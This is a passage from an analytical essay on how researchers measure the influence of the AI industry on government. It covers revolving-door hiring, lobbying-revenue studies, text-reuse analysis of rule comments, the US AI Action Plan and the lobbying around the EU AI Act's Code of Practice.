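| LinkedIn and company announcements | Jobs in both directions, usually with dates | People who have no profile or leave a job off it |
| Congressional staff directories | Who worked for which member or committee, and when | Most of the executive branch |
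| Financial disclosures | Senior US officials' recent employers and investments | Junior officials, and some temporary ones whose forms are confidential |
| Ethics waivers | Conflicts of interest that the US government has decided to tolerate | Conflicts that officials resolved by selling assets or standing aside |
| UK clearances | Jobs that former ministers and senior officials take within two years of leaving | Moves into government, and later jobs |

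Former British ministers need clearance for new jobs only for two years after leaving office, so later moves don't produce published advice. Rishi Sunak stopped being prime minister in July 2024 and became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, so the committee that then handled clearances published its advice to him. George Osborne left the Treasury in 2016 and joined OpenAI nearly ten years later, so he didn't need clearance.

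American lobbying filings can leave out people who spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying, because they do not have to register. Sunlight Foundation's *All cooled off* (2015) gives the example of four former senators, none of whom had registered. Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Shadow Lobbyists Run Rampant in the Swamp* describes a study of 109 former members of Congress and senior staff who worked at lobbying firms between 1998 and 2012 and might have been lobbying without registering. The researchers checked whether a firm's reported revenue rose when one of these people joined and fell when one left. The underlying paper, *Shadow Lobbyists* (2020), estimates that they could explain 4.9% of the growth in the industry's revenue, compared with 24.0% for former officials who did register. A study that counted only registered former officials would therefore miss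 about a sixth of the growth that former officials could explain (4.9 ÷ 28.9).

Disclosure forms can reveal financial interests that a career history doesn't. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's lead adviser on AI until March 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks ties between companies and officials, cites a *New York Times* analysis that found 708 technology investments in his disclosure, 449 of them in AI. The White House gave Sacks waivers that let him work on AI policy. These documents prove that he had a conflict of interest, but not that he would have given different advice without the investments.

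### What lobbyists lose when a senator leaves

Former officials who become lobbyists often earn a lot, but clients may be paying for their knowledge of Congress or their general ability rather than their contacts. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these explanations by looking at what happens to lobbyists when a senator they used to work for leaves office. Such a lobbyist loses a contact in power but keeps her knowledge and ability, so if her income falls, clients must have been paying partly for the contact.

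In simplified form, the method fits this equation:

log(revenue) = a + b + d × C

The constant a for each lobbyist accounts for lasting differences in talent, and the constant b for each period accounts for changes that affect all lobbyists. C is 1 while the lobbyist's former boss is in office and 0 afterwards, so d measures the value of the connection.

Suppose two lobbyists each bring in $500,000 a year. The senator one of them used to work for retires, and her revenue falls to $400,000. The senator the other used to work for stays in office, and his revenue rises to $520,000. If her revenue would otherwise have grown as his did, losing the senator reduced it by 23% (1 − 400 ÷ 520).

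Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their lobbying revenue when the senator left office, and the loss was larger if the senator had been more senior. An earlier summary of the research, *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists* (2010), estimated that the typical lobbyist lost $177,000 a year for at least three years. An early version of the paper, *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found similar effects for former aides to House members only if the member had been senior or had sat on certain committees.

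This design is much stronger than a headcount because it compares the same lobbyists before and after a change they didn't choose, their senator leaving office. Their revenue drops abruptly when the senator leaves instead of sliding beforehand, which suggests the drop isn't just a sign that weaker staff may work for weaker politicians whose careers were already in decline. The drop also appeared among a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, when clients would have had little time to prepare, according to the working paper as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), a post on an economics blog.

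### Do lobbyists follow people or issues?

When a legislator moves to the armed services committee, a health care lobbyist who knows the legislator should start working on defence if she sells access, but stay in health care if she sells expertise. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tested this with filings that named about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They could find only about 14,000 of them in an online directory with biographies, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign.

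They then took every legislator who changed committees and paired each one with every active lobbyist, which gave 8.8 million pairs. Their equation, with its constants for each lobbyist, politician and Congress left out, was

N = α₀ + α₁C + α₂O + α₃F

N is the number of issues that were new to both the legislator and the lobbyist after the move, and C is 1 if the two were connected before the move. O is the number of issues they had in common before the move, and F is the number of the legislator's new issues that the lobbyist already worked on. If lobbyists follow people, α₁ should be positive.

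The estimated effect of a connection on shared new issues was 0.123 without constants for individual lobbyists and legislators, and 0.03 with them. The smaller estimate means about one extra shared new issue for every 33 connected pairs. It is clearly different from zero, but adding the constants removed three-quarters of the original effect.

Bertrand and colleagues also found evidence that expertise matters. Politicians mostly had ties to lobbyists of their own party, but they were more likely to cross party lines for specialists, which is consistent with wanting information. Clients paid more on average for both specialists and connected lobbyists, though the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party also earned more when that party was in power, while specialists did not earn more when their issue became prominent in Congress.

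The donation measure picked up only 40.5% of the 1,354 pairs of lobbyists and former bosses in the data of Blanes i Vidal and colleagues. The other pairs shared significantly fewer issues, and Bertrand and colleagues suggest that some of those relationships may have lapsed. A count of former officials at AI companies may therefore include people who are no longer in touch with their former bosses.

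### A price is not a policy change

These two studies measure what clients pay for and which subjects lobbyists work on, but not whether a government decision changed as a result. As in Kang's study of energy lobbying, a connection can be worth paying for even if it almost never changes a decision, because so much money depends on each law.

Clients may also pay for early news of a bill or for advice on what a senator's constituents want. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* discusses research that emphasizes former officials' knowledge of how government works over their contacts. Clients can buy that knowledge as insurance against surprises. This explanation doesn't fit the revenue drop well, because lobbyists still know how government works after a senator retires. The drop would fit the account in which lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them, since clients would stop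 paying once their ally left and they had nobody to help.

Dwidar and Thomas (2024) chose an outcome closer to influence, the success of interest groups with federal agencies' rules. They argue that learning to lobby an agency takes a long time, and they test whether groups that hire its former officials have more success. The comparison still has a selection problem, since groups that can attract former officials probably have better lawyers too. In their review *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi name the effect of lobbying on governments' policy choices as one of the field's main unresolved methodological problems.

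### Officials who audition for their next job

An official who wants an industry job may have a reason to be a tough regulator, because that can show skill, which employers may prefer. People who worry about the revolving door often assume that such an official will be lenient.

Shepherd and You's *Exit Strategy* found evidence that congressional staff who later become lobbyists influence their offices' work. Members of Congress who employed future lobbyists got more legislation moving, especially in those staffers' last term. Political Science Now's *The Evolving Revolving Door Between Congress and the Lobbying Industry* gives the example of Representative John Carter, who had four future lobbyists on his staff from 2003 to 2005 and two from 2005 to 2007. The number of bills he sponsored fell from seven to four, though his committee posts changed little. A difference of three bills could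 easily be chance, so the case only illustrates the pattern. The extra legislative work may not benefit the public, because Shepherd and You found that it went disproportionately into subjects that lobbying clients care about. They also found that lobbying firms got more access to the office before the staffer left.

The evidence on regulators conflicts. In 2015, Ed deHaan and three other accounting researchers found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had generally been more aggressive in enforcement. In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

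The two explanations make different predictions about AI. Officials who are showing off should be rigorous with every developer, while those doing favours should be softer on a future employer than on its rivals. A researcher could test this by comparing how staff at the US government's centre for testing AI models assessed OpenAI's and Google's models before leaving for OpenAI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot currently make this comparison.

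### Counting the moves in AI

Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) was published on 3 August and listed 98 senior officials who had gone to AI companies, chip makers, lobby groups, consultancies and investors. A week later the total was over 100, and the group had widened one category of employer from venture capital firms to investment firms generally. The total depends on how thoroughly the group searched and how broadly it defined the industry.

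| Source | Count | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving Door Project, August 2026 | Over 100 | Senior Biden officials now in the AI industry, broadly defined |
| Revolving Door Project, August 2026 | 48 | Those at OpenAI (22), Anthropic (14), Meta (9) and Palantir (3) |
| Bellan, May 2025 | More than 36 | Employees, allies and investors of four technology billionaires who took federal posts |
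| LegiStorm, 2025 | 866 | Members of Congress and their staff who became lobbyists, for any industry |
| AI Security Institute | 3 of 5 | Named leaders who have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind |

The company figures come from Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), which argues that a future Democratic administration should keep these former officials out of senior posts. The four OpenAI hires it names came from defence and national security posts or from the office that subsidises chip factories. These hires may be more useful for government contracts and infrastructure than for safety rules. One of the Anthropic hires had set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force.

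The tracker gives no total against which to judge its count of a hundred people. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, so a hundred would be at most about 2.5% of them, and the tracker doesn't show how many Biden officials went to banks, law firms or universities. Moves out of government also rose overall after the change of president. LegiStorm (2026), which compiles data on congressional staff, found 866 moves from Congress to lobbying in 2025, a record and 60% more than in 2024. AI companies would probably have hired more former officials that year even if they had not tried any harder to recruit them.

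The count of moves into government is even less precise. *How Silicon Valley's influence in Washington benefits the tech elite* (Bellan, 2025) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of people close to Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey. The count includes "allies", a term that could cover almost anyone. Companies that the four own, founded or invested in had won about $6 billion in federal contracts since January 2025, but some would have won contracts anyway, since Musk's SpaceX was already one of the government's main launch companies.

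Investors are well represented in the administration. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI holdings (Fortune, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, another former partner, became a senior adviser on AI policy (Common Dreams). Kupor's office has started a programme to hire 1,000 engineers and specialists. If many of them come from AI companies, they will far outnumber the political appointees in the existing counts, though most will probably work on government computer systems rather than regulation.

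Industry experience is almost a requirement for jobs at the bodies that test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute lists Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. The institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profits, but it gives no breakdown by former employer, so nobody can calculate the share from industry using its figures.

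The American centre had the opposite experience. It hired Collin Burns as director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, who came from government science agencies, resigned in July. Past employment at an AI company can therefore lead someone to lose a government post as well as help them get one.

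Political connections can also hurt a company. The Information reported that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff had aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. That fits the finding that lobbyists earn more when their party holds power. It also suggests that a company that hired a Biden official after January 2025 wanted either the official's expertise or connections that would be useful if Democrats won a later election.

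A researcher would have to build by hand a list of people who have moved between companies and the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The EU's official directory names managers but not their previous employers. Commission staff need permission for new jobs for two years after they leave. The Commission publishes information on its most senior leavers, but this covers few of the technical staff who assess models.

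### Placements paid for by people worried about AI risk

Company hires are only part of the movement into AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, pays fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy's funding supported more than a dozen such fellows. The Revolving Door Project's tracker omits them because it covers only moves to industry.

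Companies have also paid for placements in government. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices.

Showing that these people carry influence takes the same evidence no matter who pays them. A senator whose office takes a Horizon fellow may sponsor a bill on dangerous AI models, but an office that wanted an AI fellow was probably already interested in the issue. The same selection problem arises when OpenAI hires an official who always favoured light rules. The fellow may also help the office do more work without changing anyone's mind, as lobbyists do in Hall and Deardorff's model.

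Fellowships would be easier to study than company hires because they start and end on dates fixed in advance, and offices that ask for a fellow but do not get one would make a good comparison group. If the bills and hearing questions on AI risk from those offices increased as much as those from offices with fellows, the programme probably had little influence. Horizon would need to release its list of offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one, and the companies would need to do the same for the fellows they fund.

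### Departures that could serve as an experiment

Repeating the study by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues for AI would require officials who left for reasons unrelated to AI. The end of the Biden administration is a poor choice, because every connection to it lost value on the same day that AI policy changed. Burns's removal is worse, because his link to an AI company was reportedly the cause. Sacks's exit in March didn't end his connection to government, because he went on to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

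Peter Kyle left the UK technology department in September 2025, in a reshuffle set off by the deputy prime minister's resignation over her taxes. Because the reshuffle began for reasons unrelated to AI, his move helps test whether a company's access depends on the individual minister. Anthropic had met Kyle often but is missing from the department's list of ministers' meetings for the following quarter. But this is one minister and one company, and Anthropic may have had less to discuss.

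Elections provide more cases, because some members of Congress lose or retire every two years and their former aides include lobbyists with AI clients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 24% drop in lobbyists' revenue, a researcher would need about 40 lobbyists whose former boss had left Congress and a much larger group whose boss had stayed. Detecting a 12% drop would take about 170 whose boss had left. These figures assume that a lobbyist's revenue often changes by half from one year to the next (a standard deviation of 0.6 in logarithms).

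Public Citizen counted 3,570 lobbyists who reported lobbying on AI in 2025. If about 11% were former aides, as among the lobbyists with biographies in Bertrand and colleagues' data, there would be about 390. If an eighth of members leave at each election, about 50 of those aides would lose a former boss. About 40% of lobbyists work in-house, as many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, and have no separate revenue figure, so perhaps 30 usable cases would remain. The real number would be lower, because many former bosses left Congress long ago. Even with 30 cases per election, detecting a 24% drop in revenue would take two elections, and detecting a 12% drop would take six.

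To measure a connection's influence rather than its price, a researcher would compare what companies asked for with what officials adopted, before and after the connected official left office. If losing the connection cut the chance that officials adopted a request from 30% to 20%, the study would need about 290 requests from each period to detect the drop. The requests would have to come from many companies and many rules, because requests about the same rule tend to succeed or fail together.

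## Do companies' requests appear in the final rules?

Researchers need written records to compare what companies asked for with what officials adopted, so they use comments on draft rules and the published rules. Some judge how close the published rule came to what each group wanted, while others use software to search it for the group's own words. With either method, they can learn whether a group got what it asked for, but not whether it would have got it without asking.

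### Scoring a rule against a request

Political scientists call the first approach preference attainment. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes it as comparing the outcome with each group's ideal point, the outcome it would choose if it could decide alone.

Suppose an agency drafts a rule on testing AI models before release. A researcher sets up a scale from 0 (no testing) to 10 (independent testing of every advanced model). Two readers who don't know who wrote which document then place each comment, the draft and the final rule on the scale. They put the draft at 6 and the final rule at 5. With D for the draft, F for the final rule and I for a group's ideal point, the researcher can calculate two scores:

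Closeness = 1 − |F − I| / 10

Movement = |D − I| − |F − I|

| Group | Ideal point | Closeness | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 2 | 0.7 | +1 |
| Campaign group | 8 | 0.7 | −1 |
| University lab | 5 | 1.0 | +1 |

The company and the campaign group have the same closeness score, even though the rule moved towards the company. The university lab scores best, although it may only have submitted a sensible letter. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall) compared several such measures using simulations and European data, and showed that the choice of measure affects the findings.

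Neither score accounts for what the rule would have been without a group's lobbying. If the finance ministry had been pushing for a 3 and the campaign group's protests kept the rule at 5, the group had a lot of influence, but its movement score is negative. Dür warns about this case, in which a group succeeds by preventing a worse outcome.

The ideal points are also uncertain. A company that would be content with a 4 may ask for a 2 because it expects the agency to compromise. Its closeness score then understates how satisfied it is with a 5.

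### Good scores without influence

A group with moderate views will score well even without influence. Suppose the final rule is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 10, and nobody influences it. A group whose ideal point is 5 will be 2.5 points away on average, so its average closeness will be 0.75. A group that wants no testing at all will be 5 points away on average and score only 0.5. Over hundreds of rules, the moderate group would look more powerful.

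Companies can also raise their score by requesting small changes. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* analyzed economically important American rules and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests for substantive changes.

Suppose one AI company makes ten requests for clearer definitions, each with a 55% chance of success whether or not the company writes. Another makes ten requests for lighter testing, and its arguments raise the chance of each from 5% to 25%. On average, the first company gets 5.5 of its requests and the second gets 2.5. Counting granted requests would make the first company look more than twice as influential, but its requests had no effect, while the second company's arguments won two additional changes on average.

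Large organisations may get the policies they want with little lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations said that policy matched their goals more closely, even when they had lobbied little. This fits the idea that governments look after economically important interests without being asked, though the survey measured only what the leaders believed.

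Low scores are also hard to interpret. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, they report that business got what it wanted less often than citizen groups did. In the fuller academic paper, *Interest group success in the European Union*, they add that business can protect its interests when groups disagree little or when the European Parliament has a limited role. These scores begin with the Commission's proposal, so they would not count a company's earlier success in persuading the Commission to drop a harsher idea.

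### Looking for the company's words

Text-reuse software does not require placing anyone on a scale. The working paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) used it on rules that American financial regulators wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act. The program breaks the draft, the final rule and each comment into overlapping phrases of ten words. It then counts the words in phrases that appear in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Two people rarely write the same ten words in a row by chance, and excluding the draft's text keeps commenters from getting credit for quoting the agency.

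Suppose a draft says that "each covered model must be tested by an independent evaluator". A company proposes adding "or by qualified internal staff who did not take part in building the model", and the agency puts those 14 words into the final rule. The company scores 14, which is a fair sign that it got a loophole. But if the company writes only that the tests should be voluntary, and the agency replaces "must" with "should", the company scores zero despite winning a much bigger change.

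Matches can also be false positives. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the company and the agency may both have copied a law or an international standard. If a trade association sends its members a template, each member that uses it scores as highly as the association. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord deals with this by sorting commenters into coalitions and checking by hand whether each coalition got what it sought.

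An agency may also repeat a company's words to reject them. American final rules open with a preamble, where the agency explains its choices and answers comments. Only the rule text after it is binding, but Carpenter and colleagues counted matches in both. Counting only the rule text could miss some real successes, because when an agency deletes a requirement, the rule text has no words to match. In one of the five highest-scoring comments, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to drop a requirement. The SEC did so and cited the comment in its explanation.

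Software that compares the meaning of sentences makes a different mistake, classing substantive changes as light edits. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and used a language program to measure how similar each duty was in the draft and the final rule. Among 116 duties that had drawn many comments, the program classed 58 as lightly edited. When Fan and Yao read the same duties and asked whether a company would have to behave differently under the new wording, they found only 15 light edits. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the program and the human readers was 0.137, compared with 0.816 between the human readers. A program of this kind would probably class a change from "must" to "should" as a light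 edit because it barely alters the sentence.

### Evidence from American rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from businesses influenced the content of final rules and that other comments did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of a rule's comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage.

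Agencies' own tactics could produce part of this pattern. An agency that expects companies to object may propose a stricter rule than it wants, then retreat to the one it had planned. The final rule would move towards what the companies wanted even if their arguments had not persuaded the agency. To exclude this explanation, a researcher would need the agency's internal plans from before the draft.

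Carpenter and colleagues studied a much larger set of 264,709 comments on 239 Dodd-Frank rulemakings. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up, and compared those organisations with similar ones that had not commented. A commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets had a 29% chance of commenting on at least one rule, compared with 12% for a non-profit savings association of the same size. Among publicly traded companies, the chance rose from about 7% for a company worth $1 billion to about 14% for one worth $1 trillion.

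Among the banks and companies that commented, richer ones had more of their text in the final documents. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words, and every ten financial terms with about one more. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that money helps mainly by paying for legal and technical expertise, since campaign donations and lobbying spending explained little of the link between wealth and matching text. Their analysis assumes that companies with more expertise do not otherwise differ in ways that matter to regulators, which the researchers consider a strong assumption.

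The individual cases are more varied than the averages. The comment with the most matching text came from a law firm representing the US Chamber of Commerce and several other clients, and it included a marked-up copy of the SEC's proposal. But the five highest scorers included Occupy the SEC, a campaign group that wanted a rule on banks' investments to cover the personal investments of the banks' top employees, and the SEC made that change.

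Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) gives a reason to discount some of the wealthy organisations' success. It tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, separately from the preambles. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect themselves in court, where a judge may ask whether they considered the objections. Some of the matching text that Carpenter and colleagues found in preambles may therefore come from agencies rebutting wealthy companies. The Mercatus analysis similarly found that agencies replied at length to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy because of them.

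Fan and Yao's results also raise the possibility that most changes have little to do with comments. They matched 70,075 comments to the duties in EPA rules from 2010 to 2022. The EPA revised 69.0% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within the same rulemaking, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The EPA revised duties with at least one opponent no more often than duties with at least one supporter (62.3% and 68.3%).

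Only 684 of the 12,243 duties had drawn any matched comment. Even if the EPA revised all 684, at least 89% of its revisions were to duties that no matched commenter had mentioned. The true share of revisions to duties that no commenter had mentioned is probably lower, because many organisations send their comments as attachments, and Fan and Yao included only 1,634 of these. A duty discussed only in a missing attachment would look as if nobody had mentioned it. Still, an agency has many other reasons to change its text, such as a White House review, a court case or a change of mind among its own engineers.

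These studies found that business comments, especially expert ones, are associated with changes in American rules more often than other comments are, but nobody has shown how many of those changes would have happened anyway. Written comments may also influence rules less than meetings do, since Libgober found that meetings with the Federal Reserve were associated with larger share price gains than written comments were.

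### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of comments on American AI policy, does not measure whether requests succeeded. It examines whether companies flood regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, which legal scholars call information capture. The researchers collected 40 federal dockets on AI, some proposing rules and others requesting information, and kept only those to which the agency later responded with a document such as a report or guidance. After they removed short comments, which came mostly from individuals, and copies from mass campaigns, 2,664 comments remained. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited.

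The table gives their estimates for comments of equal length. The last column applies the ratios to a typical business comment, which cites about four sources.

| Commenter | Citations compared with business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
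| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

That conclusion depends on comparing comments of equal length, which leaves out part of what information capture means. In the researchers' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. A business that writes twice as much as a university would therefore be expected to cite about as many sources, while giving officials twice as much to read. Companies can also leave the formal evidence to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. And a company that describes its own safety tests in detail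 gives the regulator information that outsiders may be unable to check, even if it cites nothing.

Commenters of all types commonly cited their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters that the researchers examined, 55.8% did so at least once, and 38 accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

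The study measures how much evidence commenters supply, which may differ from how much they influence the rules. For example, a university could cite 50 papers without changing a rule that a company changes with one practical objection and no citations. Tran and colleagues point out that many of the 40 dockets have not led to regulation, so they had no outcome to test influence against. They also did not record what each comment asked the government to do. To measure preference attainment with their data, a researcher would have to code the requests in the 2,664 comments and find the dockets that produced a decision.

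### Company submissions and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration issued a request for information asking the public what should go into an AI Action Plan, and in July it published the plan, with 30 policy goals. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a paper by Dinesh for a student research programme at Georgetown University, compares the plan with submissions from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir.

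| Provision in the plan | What companies had asked for |
|---|---|
| Less federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules | Amazon, Google and OpenAI wanted federal rules to override state ones |
| Federal guidelines and research on evaluating models | Amazon and Anthropic wanted the government to build up its ability to evaluate models |
| Support for open models, which anyone can download | Meta made this its top priority |
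| A possible nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act | Meta asked for a nationwide permit |
| Stronger enforcement of export controls on AI chips | Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser controls |

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider relevant comments on binding rules, but the plan is a statement of policy. The Act therefore doesn't support Dinesh's argument that the similarities can't be coincidence. Even where the duty applies, officials can consider a comment and reject it, as Love found they often do.

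The permit is the best evidence of influence in the comparison because few people would have suggested something so specific, whereas many could have thought of supporting open models. But other companies that build data centres may have made the same request, perhaps earlier and in private. The provision on state laws is weaker evidence because Trump and his advisers already wanted fewer AI rules, and because cutting a state's funding is not the same as overriding its laws.

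Dinesh treats export controls as a case where national security limited the industry's influence. But the industry was divided, and Anthropic asked for tighter controls in its submission. A researcher who scored each company separately would count this as a win for Anthropic and a loss for the other three, even though none of them may have affected the outcome.

Amazon and Anthropic asked the government to do more work on safety. Officials who agreed would have strengthened oversight at a company's request, but the government already had a centre for testing models, and its staff presumably wanted to keep testing them.

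The comparison also lacks a full list of requests. Dinesh discusses five areas in which the companies' wishes matched or conflicted with the plan. If 20 of the seven companies' requests appeared in the plan, that would be a much weaker record out of 100 requests than out of 25. The submissions are public, so researchers could count the requests from the companies and from the universities, unions and campaign groups that responded to the same call for input. If those groups' requests succeeded just as often, the matches for AI companies would be little evidence of special influence.

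### Drafts of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, a researcher's choice of starting draft can decide who appears to have won. One safety duty in the AI Act changed like this:

| Text | Duty of developers of general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce risks |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No duty specific to these models |
| Parliament's version, June 2023 | Applies to every developer of a "foundation model" |
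| Final Act, 2024 | Applies only to models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable |

The final Act was worse for developers of the most capable models than the Commission's proposal. It was better for developers as a group than the Parliament's version, because it exempted most of them from a duty the Parliament had included. Microsoft had argued for voluntary commitments, so the Act was stricter on the most capable models than the company wanted. Lobbying may have narrowed the duty, but some large member states also opposed binding rules for advanced models. The published texts can't show whether companies had persuaded those governments or whether the governments wanted to protect their own developers.

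Padeiro's (2024) master's thesis, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, examines five technology companies and the Council, where the member states negotiate. Padeiro sets out to show how lobbying affected the Act but makes the common mistake of assuming from the start that it did. A researcher who assumes this is likely to read any provision the companies liked as evidence that lobbying worked.

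### One risk moves off the mandatory list

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Working groups with their own chairs drafted the code for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory researched with LobbyControl, is the best account of the companies' part in the drafting. It uses interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states.

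The second draft of the Code divided risks into "systemic risks", which developers had to assess, and additional risks that they could consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make it optional, and the drafters did so in the third draft. Developers then had to assess it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

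According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the drafters made exactly the change that the two companies had requested. The companies' identical wording suggests that they coordinated or both copied from the same trade association, but it doesn't explain why the drafters agreed.

Two explanations besides company influence fit the same texts. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the drafters could have taken that condition from the law. Other risks to fundamental rights were already optional in the second draft, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group that took part, so moving discrimination to the optional list could have been meant to treat similar risks alike. Critics can answer that the Act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which would have justified moving all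 of these risks onto the mandatory list instead.

Copyright changed in the same direction. It is not a safety rule, but it shows how far drafters can weaken a duty without removing it:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data obtained from others | Carry out "copyright due diligence" | "Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Output that breaches copyright | Prohibit such uses of the model | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |

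Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also resisted outside evaluation of their models, but much less than they resisted the copyright rules. Combining everything in the Code into one score would hide that difference.

### Who was outnumbered

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders" in the writing of the Code. This was correct in number of organisations. The AI Office approved nearly 400 participants, and roughly 30 of them, or about 8%, were on the reported list of model developers that it invited to separate workshops with the chairs.

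The other 350 or so organisations had less access. They attended crowded meetings where they had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. They couldn't speak unless they had a slot, and sources said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible, according to van der Geest. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

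Developers have to carry out the tests and know which ones are feasible, which is a practical reason to meet them separately. That would justify hearing from them early, but not withholding the minutes from everyone else.

The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to Corporate Europe Observatory's questions when the group published its account. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had publicly promised in February 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google criticised it. Her promise could have been a concession to the companies, but Ursula von der Leyen's Commission had also made competitiveness its priority, and the American government was attacking European digital rules. Vice President JD Vance's warning at the Paris summit in February came early enough that it could have influenced the third draft, but a critical letter from the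 American mission to the EU, which Bloomberg reported at the end of April, came too late.

The companies also had leverage that commenters on an ordinary rule lack, because the Code needed their signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would participate. One civil society participant thought the drafters wanted to give the developers just enough to get them to sign. If so, the threat of not signing influenced the Code even if nobody found the companies' arguments convincing.

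The final Code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include discrimination. Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and Meta refused.

### Requests from before the draft

Comments on a published draft can't show how companies influenced it before publication. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research documenting extensive influence by organised groups both before and during the comment period.

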